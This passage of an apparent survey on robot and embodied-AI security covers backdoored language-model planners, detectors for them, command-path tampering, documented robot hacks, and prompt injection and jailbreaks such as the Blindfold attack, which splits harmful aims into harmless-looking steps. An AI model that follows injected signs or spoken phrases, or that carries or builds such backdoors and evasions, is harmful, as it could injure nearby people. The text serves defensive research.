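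In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a planner that lists a robot's steps, without changing the planner's language model. The model runs on a central server, and each robot adds a "soft prompt", a short list of trained numbers that adapts the model to the robot's tasks. The attacker supplies the soft prompt's training data or controls the training itself, and later adds a trigger word to a request.

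The planner writes normal household plans unless the trigger is present, in which case it writes a harmful sequence, such as finding a knife, grabbing it and cutting a hand. Across seven language models with two trigger words each, the attack success rate ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The rate includes partial credit, so a plan that only finds and grabs the knife counts as two thirds of a success. This makes little difference here, because even at 97.3%, at most 8.1% of the plans can be missing any of the three steps.

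Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a plan on a physical arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. Asked to serve an apple, the arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife, and in the last step directed it at the hand instead of the apple. The trigger seems to replace only the end of an ordinary plan here, although the attack trains the planner to produce the whole harmful sequence. In another test, two trigger words made the same planner produce two different harmful plans, each with a success rate of 99.1%.

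If an attacker uses many trigger words, the planner may start to treat any unfamiliar word as a trigger. With ten words chosen by hand or at random, other words set off the attack in up to 71.6% of tests, often enough that users would soon notice. A program that chose the words as a set reduced this to 2.5%.

The average success rate for normal plans changed little after the attack, but the rates for some individual tasks changed much more. In a household simulator, Llama-2-7B's plans succeeded in 68.8% of runs before the attack and 70.7% after it. Success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A developer who compared individual tasks might notice these changes, though ordinary retraining could also cause them.

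Al Nahian and colleagues tested no defences. The strongest text defence against misspelled instructions replaces each request with the closest entry on a list of known commands, which should also remove an added nonsense word. A planner's output is easier to inspect than a VLA's because it is readable text, so another program can reject a command like "cut hand" before the arm moves.

### Detecting a trigger while the robot works

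A substitute task consists of normal movements, so the detector in *TMT* monitors the model's internal signals instead of the motion. One check compares the vectors entering the language model, which represent the camera image and instruction, with those from normal runs. The other predicts how the vectors should change from one layer to the next and measures the error. Either check can raise an alarm. The defender needs trusted runs and access to the model's internals, but no examples of the trigger.

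The detector learned from normal runs of three LIBERO-Long tasks and then monitored OpenVLA-OFT on the other seven. The delay in the table is measured from when the trigger appears to the first alarm, averaged over runs with an alarm.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected, % | Normal runs with a false alarm, % | Average delay, model queries | Detected by the input check alone, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
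| BadVLA | 100 | 0.57 | 0 | 100 |
| GoBA | 83.4 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| DropVLA | 73.6 | 0 | 5.7 | 15.2 |

On GoBA, none of the ten other methods detected more than 43% of the triggered runs, and the one that detected the most also raised false alarms in 43% of normal runs. But even *TMT*'s false-alarm rate of 8.6% would be a problem in daily use, because if one run in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

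For DropVLA, the delay matters more than the false alarms. At eight actions per query, a delay of 5.7 queries is about 45 actions, by which time the gripper may already have dropped the knife. Calibration partly explains the missed runs, since every triggered run scored higher than every normal run (an AUC of 1.0) and a different threshold could have caught them all. However, that threshold is hard to find without having seen the attack.

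These rates also depend on the detector having already flagged and confirmed a triggered run on a familiar task. It needs that run to choose which pair of layers the second check will watch on new tasks. If an attacker first used the trigger during an unfamiliar task, the input check would probably be the only protection, and it caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs under those conditions.

Attacks are much easier to detect on familiar tasks. When the detector learned from normal runs of all the tasks, it caught 95.4% of GoBA runs with 0.6% false alarms, and 100% of DropVLA runs with 1.25% false alarms. It therefore suits a factory robot with a fixed set of jobs better than a household robot. On a physical arm with two unfamiliar tasks and 30 runs per task, it caught every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. RND, a general method for detecting unusual data, did equally well, so that test doesn't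 show an advantage for the new detector.

*TMT* also describes a way to repair a backdoored model. A frozen copy of the model supplies the actions it would take without the trigger, and a second copy learns to take the same actions when the trigger is present. With the trigger present, success at the user's tasks rose from almost zero to 92–96%. The repair requires the defender to have identified the trigger and be able to reproduce it.

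The experiments did not test an adaptive attacker, who would train a backdoor to keep the internal signals close to normal. An attacker with as much control over training as Huang and colleagues assume could add this as another training goal.

### Backdoors with an off switch

Syeda and Elmahallawy planted backdoors that an attacker can switch off to avoid detection. In one version, the trigger combines the arm's starting pose with a tag at the end of the instruction. One tag activates the harmful behaviour, while another makes the robot behave normally even when the arm starts in the trigger pose. A more complex version also requires a faint pattern in the camera image. The model learns during training to ignore incomplete combinations, so a tester who found two of the three triggers would still see normal behaviour.

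With 20% of the demonstrations altered, the two versions succeeded in 63–71% of tests on smolVLA. The tag for normal behaviour reduced this to 0%. The tests used 100 separate camera frames per condition and checked only whether the first predicted action was close to the harmful one, not whether the robot completed the task. In practice, someone could not maintain the pose trigger just by moving the arm into position before the start, because the altered demonstrations gave the model the same false joint readings at every step, wherever the arm was.

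The main claim that the switchable backdoors are stealthy rests on Isolation Forest, an algorithm that flags unusual data points. It flagged 96–98% of triggered inputs for an older pose-based backdoor but only 1–18% for the switchable ones. Since Syeda and Elmahallawy set it to flag about 10% of normal inputs, it would barely distinguish the new attacks from normal inputs. Yet a comparison of the overall distribution of actions easily detected both versions on the same models, as did a test that presented the triggered input twice. The low Isolation Forest figures may come from inputs with the attack switched off. In their LIBERO experiments, Syeda and Elmahallawy cite a near-zero difference in actions as evidence that the suppressed behaviour matches normal behaviour, which suggests that they measured this difference with the attack switched off.

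The attacks were weaker on OpenVLA in LIBERO, with success rates between 24% and 50%. OpenVLA doesn't receive joint readings, so the pose trigger became part of the text. According to the paper's results, comparing action distributions missed the attacks there, but according to its limitations section, it caught them in most suites. A demonstration on a physical arm used scripted movements rather than a trained model.

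A detector like *TMT* has to catch one attack on a familiar task before it can protect unfamiliar ones, so an attacker with an off switch could still evade it by keeping the backdoor inactive during familiar tasks. Neither paper tests an off switch against such a detector.

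## Altering commands after the model has issued them

Patches, misspelled instructions and backdoors all make a model output the wrong action. An intruder on the command path doesn't need to affect the model. Even if the model interprets "put the bowl on the stove" correctly and outputs a good action chunk, the arm can drop the bowl if someone rewrites the joint targets before they reach the motors.

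Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on robots that use large pretrained models, describe the last part of the path with two equations:

cₜ = K(aₜ, xₜ) and xₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ, cₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the model chooses, xₜ is the robot's state, K is the software that converts aₜ into motor commands cₜ, and E is the hardware that executes them. If an intruder replaces cₜ with c′ₜ, the next state is E(xₜ, c′ₜ), regardless of aₜ. An intruder can also alter K through the controller's settings or firmware, without changing any messages.

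### Five kinds of tampering

The ways of tampering with a command differ in the access they require:

- Injecting means sending extra commands alongside the genuine ones. The intruder needs a way to write to the network or bus.
- Modifying means changing a genuine command in transit. The intruder has to sit between sender and receiver, or control a program that handles the command.
- Replaying means recording genuine commands and sending them again later. The intruder doesn't have to understand them, so encryption alone does not prevent it.
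- Delaying means holding a command back until the robot's situation has changed.
- Dropping means discarding a command.

Injecting false commands is often the easiest method, but the drive still receives the genuine ones. Suppose a controller sends a joint target every 10 milliseconds, a false one follows 0.1 milliseconds later, and the drive always moves towards the latest target. The drive then follows the genuine target only 1% of the time. If the drive detects the conflict, it may shut down, so the attempted hijack freezes the robot instead.

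An attacker who can only drop messages can still influence where the arm goes. If a chunk contains eight displacements of 1 cm and the last three never arrive, the gripper stops 3 cm short of the bowl. Signing the commands would expose forgeries but wouldn't recover dropped messages.

### A car, a surgical robot and a factory arm

Three experiments between 2015 and 2017 showed that these attacks can cause physical movement. The machines took their commands from a driver, a surgeon and a fixed program, not from a VLA.

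In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They entered through the entertainment system, then replaced the firmware of a chip that connected it to the car's CAN bus. A CAN message identifies its content but doesn't prove who sent it, so the car's control units acted on the researchers' messages. While a journalist drove the Jeep on a highway, Miller and Valasek cut the engine's drive to the wheels. They also disabled the brakes at low speed. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was reversing slowly, because the steering unit ignored such commands in other conditions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

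In 2016, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues tested an attack on the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. Its software converts the surgeon's hand movements into motor commands about a thousand times per second and checks each command against safety limits. The researchers placed malware on the control computer, between this check and the circuit boards that pass commands to the motors. The malware first observed the traffic to infer when the surgeon was moving the instruments, and only then changed the commands. The changed commands made the arms jump suddenly or triggered the robot's own protection, which halted it mid-procedure.

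The safety check worked as designed, but the motors never received the command it examined. The attack only worked if someone had first installed the malware on the control computer, and the test did not involve a patient. Alemzadeh and colleagues also built a detector based on the motors' dynamics.

In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues broke into the controller of a commercial ABB industrial arm and changed the parameters of its control loop, the calculation that corrects a joint when it strays from its target. The arm then followed its programmed path less accurately, although the program was unchanged. The researchers also described how an intruder could falsify calibration data or the status on the operator's display, so that a person might approach an arm that was ready to move. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, credits this experiment with finding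 firmware backdoors and ways around the login that theoretical analysis would have missed.

Since July 2024, UN Regulation No. 155 has required manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks for all new cars in the EU. Meanwhile, homes now contain robots with cloud accounts and phone apps, so one flaw can expose thousands of machines. Finding such flaws has also become faster. The security company IOActive (2026) describes how CAI, an AI system for security testing, moved from one compromised robot to the manufacturer's message server, which still had its default administrator password. CAI found 267 connected robots there and confirmed that it could command any of them. IOActive estimates that a team would have needed days to map such a route in 2017.

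VLAs add a difficulty that Quarta and colleagues didn't face. A factory arm repeats a programmed path, so an engineer can compare today's motion with yesterday's. A VLA may take a different path to the bowl in every run, so an unusual movement is weaker evidence of tampering.

### What each layer takes on trust

An intruder's options depend on the layer they reach. The table follows the command path from the cloud to the motor.

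| Layer | Usual assumption | What an intruder could change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Only the owner and manufacturer can reach the robot through its account. | Instructions, model settings or commands, often for many robots at once |
| Middleware (ROS 2 and DDS) | Every program on the robot's network belongs there. | Joint targets, stop messages and reports of the robot's state |
| Vehicle or device bus | Every connected unit is genuine. | Steering, braking or motor messages |
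| Controller parameters | The stored calibration, limits and control settings are correct. | How far and how accurately the arm moves, without altering a command |
| Firmware | Updates come from the manufacturer. | Everything the device does, including its safety checks |
| Drive and servo line | The signal comes from the controller. | The motor's current or target angle |

In the cloud layer, the weakness is often in the check on who may control which robot. In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. Faulty access controls on the server let him access and control about 6,700 vacuums, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. DJI has since released a fix.

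Middleware has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In ROS 2, a program publishes messages under a topic name, and the DDS middleware delivers them to every program that subscribes to that topic. Unless developers switch on the optional security functions, a device that joins the network can publish too. An attacker could publish false joint targets or use the messages to reach other software on the robot.

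In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) reports that he and another researcher found that unauthenticated DDS messages could plant a program on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The program ran with root access (full administrative rights), and a button combination on the robot's handheld controller started it, so the compromise persisted. Root access is more useful to an intruder than one false movement command because it also lets them change the software that would check the next command.

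Attackers can get in through security software itself. Gong and colleagues cite an attack that used a trojanized package for SROS2, a set of tools that adds authentication and encryption to ROS 2.

### Settings, firmware and motors

A false calibration value can move an arm to the wrong place while its joint readings appear correct. If an intruder shifts the stored zero position of the base joint by 2 degrees, the gripper ends up about 2.1 cm to one side at a reach of 60 cm. The joint reading still matches the requested angle because the controller applies the same false zero to both. The model may detect the error from the next camera image, but a check that only compares commands with joint readings won't.

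An intruder who changes a robot's firmware has more freedom, because the firmware can alter both the motion and the report of it. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. An attacker could obtain the key material, alter an update and have a robot accept it. According to the entry, the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. IOActive found a simpler weakness in a window-cleaning robot, which downloaded firmware over an unencrypted connection and installed it without checking a signature.

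Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes a motor unit from the Go2 robot with its own microcontroller, an angle sensor and a connection to an RS-485 bus. The engineer Thomas Flayols opened one, extracted its firmware key through a debugging connection and wrote initial replacement firmware. He wants to make the motor usable in other projects and did not attack a robot. But with the same access, an attacker could install firmware that turns the joint to one angle and reports another, even after the command has passed every check on the main computer.

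Simpler servos are controlled by electrical pulses rather than messages. They turn to an angle set by the width of the pulse, typically between 1 and 2 milliseconds. The pulse can't carry proof of its origin, so anyone who controls the wire can set the angle. To do this, an attacker needs access to the inside of the robot or to the computer that generates the pulses.

### Root access to Unitree's robots

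The most detailed recent evidence on humanoid robots comes from a study of the Unitree G1 by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*. They analysed the robot's files and programs, recorded its network traffic and examined the Bluetooth connection that owners use to give it their Wi-Fi details. The robot did not properly check the text it received over Bluetooth, and every unit used the same encryption keys, so anyone within range could obtain root access.

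*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the G1, Go2, H1 and B2 as affected because they share firmware. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the people who discovered the exploit warned that one infected robot could find and compromise others nearby without human help.

The audit also found that DDS messages inside the G1 were unencrypted. The researchers ran an AI security agent on the robot. The agent mapped possible routes into Unitree's cloud and prepared logins, but the researchers did not complete them for ethical reasons. Most of the audit concerns data leaving the robot, and the researchers did not make the G1 perform a movement of their choosing.

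Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. That judgement warrants some caution, because in their comparison they credit the robot with having no hardcoded secrets, but the Bluetooth attack depends on such secrets.

In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access on the G1 EDU, under the name UniBLEed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes the first, which starts on the local network. A bridge passed outside messages to DDS without authentication, and file uploads to the robot's AI chat service had a flaw. An intruder could combine the two to place a file where another service would run it as root.

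The second route starts over Bluetooth. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a nearby device could request the robot's encrypted key without pairing. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the key, but it did so for any logged-in user, even one who didn't own the robot. Laflamme used the key and a memory error in the Bluetooth software to get root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

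Unitree added an ownership check to its cloud and paid Laflamme $5,000. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the check closed the route to other people's robots, but owners could still recover their own robots' keys. The Bluetooth flaws remained, and The Hacker News could not verify that any fixed firmware was available.

Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, though he tested this with only two robots in the same room. Each robot has its own key, so the cloud fix should make it much harder for an infection to spread between robots with different owners. A laboratory that registers all its robots to one account may still be exposed if an intruder gets into that account.

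The Bluetooth route reaches the computer that controls the G1's locomotion. Laflamme lists altered movement and disabled collision detection among the possible consequences, but the published accounts don't report that he made the robot walk into anything. An attacker with root access could probably make it move in some way without much more work. Making it walk to a chosen place is harder, because arbitrary joint targets would soon make it fall, but an attacker could avoid this problem by using the robot's own walking commands. Even an uncontrolled fall could injure someone, since the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

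### A fleet of 68,000 toy robots

In October 2026, reports appeared that Azdoufal had found the cloud service of Energize Lab, which makes a small talking robot called Eiliko, to be poorly protected. He could reach about 13 million conversations and the data of 68,000 robots, according to Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026). *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026) adds that these are apparently all the Eiliko robots the company has made.

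The language model runs in the cloud, so Azdoufal could change a robot's behaviour without touching the robot. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* describes how he switched a robot to a different language model, replaced its voice and rewrote its personality and memory. One robot then said that the Earth was flat. Cybernews gives a lower count of conversations, 8.3 million. It also reports that the app contacted all of the company's servers over unencrypted connections, so someone on the same network might also have been able to modify the replies in transit.

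The service exposed 68,000 robots, but Azdoufal changed the behaviour of only individual test devices, including a reporter's, and warned that an attacker could do the same to many robots at once. None of the reports describes control of the motors, and an Eiliko could do little physical harm because it weighs 230 grams, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. The same lack of protection would be much more dangerous at a company that ran VLAs for kitchen arms, because an intruder could replace the model that moves every arm.

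### Which attacks moved a machine

Reports often use "takeover" to mean root access, control of an account or control of motors. The table lists what each investigation demonstrated.

| Case | Demonstrated access | Motion caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | False messages on the vehicle bus | Loss of drive, disabled brakes, steering in slow reverse |
| Raven II, 2016 | Commands altered after the safety check | Sudden jumps and halts |
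| ABB arm, 2017 | Altered controller parameters | Inaccurate path |
| Unitree G1 audit, 2025 | Root access over Bluetooth | None shown |
| UniBLEed, 2026 | Root access over Bluetooth or the network | None reported |
| 267 robots, 2026 | Ability to send commands through the manufacturer's server | None described |
| Yarbo mower, 2026 | Remote administrator access | Driving |
| Eiliko, 2026 | Changed model, voice and memory | None described |

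Yarbo's robotic mowers are the clearest recent example of someone taking control of a robot's motors. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* explains that thousands of them shared the same default administrator password. In a test for a news site in May 2026, Andreas Makris, who co-wrote the G1 audit, remotely drove a 200-pound (91 kg) mower outside a family home while a reporter lay in its path. Starting the blades remotely was only theoretically possible. Yarbo later gave each mower its own password and restricted remote access, but kept a way for the company to connect.

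All the entries in the table come from researchers. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey that found no major, publicly documented cyberattacks on humanoids, although that was in 2025. The security company Rescana put "active exploitation" in the headline of its article on UniBLEed, but reports no known malicious use in the body. The Energize Lab case does involve criminals. Cybernews reports that hackers had already broken into one of the company's servers, but doesn't connect the intrusion to any change in a robot's behaviour.

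The lack of known malicious cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. An owner whose robot arm drops a bowl will probably suspect a fault, and an intruder with root access can delete any logs of the tampering.

### Why a secure model and a secure path do not replace each other

Training a model to ignore patches or misspellings changes how it chooses actions but can't stop someone from altering those actions afterwards. Yin and Zhang's defended version of OpenVLA, for example, would not prevent a false message from reaching a drive.

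A good model can sometimes compensate for small interference because the next image shows the result. Suppose an intruder adds 1 mm of sideways motion to every displacement, and the robot executes eight displacements per chunk. The gripper is 8 mm off course when the model receives its next image. If the model outputs a full correction over the next eight displacements, the intruder's additions cancel it, and the gripper is still 8 mm off. The closed loop keeps the error from growing but can't remove it while the tampering continues. If the intruder replaces the commands entirely, the model has no influence over the robot's motion.

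A secure path from the model to the robot also delivers the model's wrong commands unchanged. This makes an attack that uses a misspelled instruction more reliable, because nothing alters the attacker's trajectory after the model issues it.

### A corrupted model that sends genuine commands

An attack on the computer that runs the model falls between these two cases. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt a model in a computer's memory. The program sending the commands was genuine, and nobody altered the commands on the way to the motors. The change happens before the model issues a command, so it isn't command tampering by the definition used here.

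The robot was an SO-101, the same type of arm as in the trigger-word freezing experiment. It ran SmolVLA on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer common in robotics, and had to put a red cube in a box. The attacker must have physical access and expose the chip, but needs no password or network connection. A coil near the chip emits an 80-nanosecond pulse, and the resulting fault can replace small blocks of the model's data with random values. Horvath and colleagues fired the pulses at chosen moments and compared each action chunk with the one the model would otherwise have produced.

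Most pulses that occurred while the model was processing the images and instruction changed nothing. About 16% produced invalid numbers, which the robot's software can recognize. Another 3.8% changed the planned joint positions by at least 10 degrees while keeping the motion within normal limits, and 0.3% produced erratic plans that broke those limits. In the worst cases, the plan differed from the correct one by 119 to 359 degrees. The arm reared up within about half a second and in one episode lunged towards a person's hand. Because SmolVLA supplied a new chunk roughly every 0.6 seconds, later chunks brought the arm back within about two seconds.

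A pulse while the model was loading into memory could corrupt its parameters, which the robot then reused for every chunk until someone restarted it. Of 163 attempts, 17% corrupted the parameters, and a third of those (about one attempt in 18) produced dangerously erratic plans. The model on disk remained intact, so checking the stored file would not have revealed the damage.

Most of the other corrupted loads produced invalid numbers. The robot's original software stops in that case, but Horvath and colleagues changed it to discard the invalid chunk and continue with the previous plan. A freeze would therefore probably be the most common serious result of a pulse during loading on an unmodified robot.

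The attacker can choose when to fire the pulse but can't control the resulting movement, so the lunge is erratic motion rather than a hijack. Horvath and colleagues imagine someone using a small handheld device during maintenance, but they did not demonstrate such a quick attack on a closed commercial robot. Their reported robot experiments used laboratory equipment, though a cheaper pulse generator, part of a setup costing under 1,000 dollars, also caused faults.

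Signing the arm's commands would not stop this attack, because the computer would sign the corrupted ones too. A separate check for joint limits and sudden jumps would catch every plan that Horvath and colleagues class as erratic, because they define erratic plans by those two features. It would miss the plans that changed by 10 degrees or more but still looked like ordinary motion. Catching those requires verifying the model's parameters in memory or comparing the result with that of a second computation.

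## How attacks on robot actions compare with tool misuse in software agents

An attacker can make a robot do harm by tricking its software into using an ordinary function for the wrong purpose, without corrupting its model or tampering with its command path. Software agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and file storage, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Some robots have a similar design, with a language model that calls functions such as "navigate" or "grasp", so several of the controls for software agents also work for robots. Other controls depend on conditions that a moving machine doesn't meet.

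### Tool misuse and the confused deputy

"Tool Misuse and Exploitation" is the second entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 from OWASP, a nonprofit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the entry covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Auth0, an identity-management company, describes tool misuse as using a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way.

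This definition doesn't require an attacker. An agent that misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong folder has misused a tool, whereas hijacking requires an attacker who chose the outcome. The first entry on the OWASP list, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers malicious content that changes an agent's objective. An attack can involve both entries if hidden text gives the agent a new goal and the agent then uses its tools to pursue it.

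Attackers often cause tool misuse by exploiting a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a directory of system files because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

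Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from its other input. A language model processes the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text, so it can't reliably identify whose authority each sentence carries.

### Two traces side by side

Suppose a user asks a software agent to send a signed contract to a client. The agent looks for the client's address in a shared folder, where an attacker has left a note with a false "new address". Similarly, suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to take a box of medicine to ward 3. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a sign that an attacker put up to direct ward 3 deliveries to a storage room.

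| | Software agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction source | The user's request and a note in a shared folder | The nurse's request and a sign in the corridor |
| Authority | The agent's right to send the user's files | The robot's access to corridors and doors |
| Parameters | The right file, the attacker's address | The right function, the attacker's destination |
| Effect | A stranger receives the contract. | The medicine goes to the wrong room, and the robot takes a route that nobody expects. |
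| Log | A successful call to "send file" | A successful call to "navigate" |

Both attacks use permissions that the attacker doesn't have. The attacker can only put text where the agent or robot will read it. A check on whether the robot may call "navigate" would pass, because only the destination is wrong.

The logs are misleading for the same reason. An investigator needs to know which text supplied the wrong parameter. The note in the folder may still be there, with a record of who edited it. But the attacker can take the sign down, and the robot may not have stored its camera image of the sign.

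A software agent can send a file to the wrong address almost at once, while a robot travelling 100 metres at 1 metre per second takes 100 seconds to reach the wrong room. That delay gives anyone who notices time to stop the robot, but the robot can injure someone on the way.

### Robots whose language model calls functions

In these robots, a language model plans the steps and a separate program turns each step into motion. Gong and colleagues call these the planning module and the policy module. They note that language models typically do the planning, while a vision-language-action (VLA) model does both.

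Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how the company connected Google's Gemini Robotics model to Spot, its four-legged robot. The model controls Spot through tools, which are small scripts that translate the model's requests into calls to Spot's programming interface. The developers limited the model to navigating between locations, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and placing them elsewhere.

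Zealynx's *OWASP ASI02 Explained* lists three conditions under which tool misuse occurs: a tool has more privileges than the task requires, its description contains ambiguous or poisoned instructions, or several tools together produce an outcome that no single tool was authorized to produce. Spot's developers encountered a harmless form of ambiguity when simple instructions such as "put down an object" didn't produce the behaviour they expected, and they had to add context to the tool descriptions. A similar gap in a description might lead a software agent to save a document in the wrong folder, or a robot to release a glass before it is over the table.

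Prompt injection can also give an attacker access to more than the robot's movement functions. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report using it against the AI agent in Unitree's robots to run code with root access. An attacker with that access can tamper with commands and no longer has to mislead the model.

### The Go2 demonstration at Black Hat

In August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated what it calls "kinetic prompt injection" at the Black Hat USA security conference. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that the team used a Unitree Go2 with two versions of the Gemini Robotics-ER model. The team attacked only through the robot's standard camera and microphone, and did not need to break into the controller, steal credentials or change the firmware.

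In one test, phrases spoken near the robot became part of the model's context and could then make the robot behave more aggressively. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the phrases. In another test, the robot read a QR code with an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump, and its behaviour changed noticeably. The QR code is similar to the signs in CHAI, which UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) presents as the first academic study of prompt injection through a robot's surroundings.

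According to the headline of Antipov's article, the robot attacked a person, but the article describes no contact or injury. It also omits the number of trials and the success rate. The demonstration is therefore evidence that speech and images can redirect a real robot, but not of how reliably they do so.

BT6 divides the failures into three classes. In the first, an outside instruction makes the robot move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety requirements, which is close to tool misuse. In the second, the robot takes its commands from the attacker's context instead of the operator, as in OWASP's goal hijack. In the third, the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of what it heard or saw earlier. This is especially serious for emergency stops, because if the operator's "stop" goes through the same model, the attacker's earlier text may affect how the model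 responds. A stop button therefore has to bypass the model.

The team also found signs of excessive privileges in the Go2's firmware, including a skill named attack_people() and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Names don't prove what these functions do, but a robot that carries parcels needs neither, and obstacle avoidance offers little protection against prompt injection if the model can turn it off.

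### Sequences of harmless-looking actions

A robot can also do harm through a series of permitted actions that each look harmless. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Blindfold, an attack that exploits this weakness in robots that plan with a language model. The attacker can give the robot commands, as a visitor to a shopping mall might, but knows nothing about its model and has only a few attempts.

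The attacker prepares the commands on another computer. A second language model first translates a harmful aim into ordinary actions. In the paper's example, blowing up someone's phone becomes finding the phone, picking it up, going to the oven and stretching out the arm. The program then identifies the action that contributes most to the harm and surrounds it with plausible, harmless ones. Finally, a rule-based checker looks for steps the robot could not perform, and the language model revises them.

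Huang and colleagues measure the attack success rate, which is the share of commands that get past the robot's safeguards, and the task success rate, which is the share of those that produce the intended physical outcome. Multiplying the two gives the share of all commands that end in harm. For example, if 80% get past the safeguards and half of those work, 40% end in harm.

In a preliminary study, a simulated household robot controlled by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, received 100 harmful instructions. With the aim stated directly, the attack success rate stayed below 55% and the task success rate below 30% in every category, so fewer than 17% of the instructions ended in harm. Splitting the instructions into steps by hand raised both rates, but the task success rate remained much lower than the attack success rate because some steps didn't fit the robot's surroundings.

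A safeguard that examined the text before and after planning blocked some of the split instructions, because mentioning a phone, an oven and an outstretched arm together still suggests the aim. Adding random steps got more instructions past the safeguard but disrupted the task more often. Blindfold is designed to avoid this trade-off by choosing extra steps that fit the scene and checking that the robot can perform the whole sequence.

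In simulators and on a real robot arm, Blindfold achieved attack success rates up to 53% higher than earlier methods and task success rates up to 68% higher. The attack success rate measures only whether an attack got past the safeguards, not how often the robot caused harm. Three defences, including a formal verification method, gave limited protection.

Blindfold doesn't quite fit the definition of tool misuse because the attacker is the person giving the commands. The robot does what its current user intended, though not what its owner intended, so asking that user to confirm the action wouldn't help.

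Whether every action is harmless also depends on what the safety check takes into account. "Stretch out the arm" looks harmless on its own, but a check that tracks the phone in the gripper and the oven in front of it could reject the step without having to infer the user's aim.

Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes PROTEA, a defence developed by the team behind the MuTRAP backdoor. PROTEA uses a language model to judge each step in light of the earlier ones. Throwing away a cardboard box may be harmless, for example, unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. Shiqi Zhang, a member of the team, calls the system "reasonably accurate", but without a measured error rate it is hard to compare with other defences. PROTEA may also share some of the planner's weaknesses, since both rely on language models.

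### From a prompt to a movement

Tool misuse in software can make a robot move. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, April 2026) traces how this could happen in a robot vehicle that receives its commands from a nearby server. The server sends the user's request and a description of the scene to a language model in the cloud, then turns the model's plan into commands.

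They examined six points where data crosses a boundary between parts of the system that trust each other less:

- between the user and the server
- between the server and the cloud model
- between an external camera and the server
- between outside information services and the server or cloud model
- between the server and the robot, over a wireless link
- between the robot and its surroundings

At each point they applied STRIDE, a standard method for finding six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that left no proof), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They then traced three attacks from the point of entry to the robot's movement.

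The shortest attack path starts with a malicious instruction from the user. The cloud model writes an unsafe plan, and the server sends the resulting commands to the robot. Nothing between the user and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe, so the only protection is the model refusing the instruction. In another attack, the attacker places text in front of the external camera. The server's vision software turns the image into a scene description that includes the text, and the model may then follow that text as an instruction.

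In the last attack, the cloud model makes an ordinary software tool call to an outside service, which returns false information that the obstacle avoidance rules don't apply in a certain area. The model then plans a movement based on this information. The call takes place inside the cloud provider's systems, so the robot's operator has no record of it. If the false information also enters the robot's memory, it can affect plans made after the attacker has gone.

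Nagaraja and colleagues also found that no component in their model keeps tamper-evident logs, which show whether someone has altered them. Without such logs, investigators would be unable to tell after an accident whether the cause was the operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor or interference on the network.

The analysis describes a system on paper, and the researchers name a test on a physical robot as a next step. That system lacks a safety check, but the analysis does not show whether commercial robots lack one too. A robot with its own collision sensors might stop before hitting a wall, though it could still drive to the wrong room. All three attacks build on published ones. Earlier researchers used malicious prompts to make real robots perform harmful actions, and others misled language models with instructions hidden in images or outside content.

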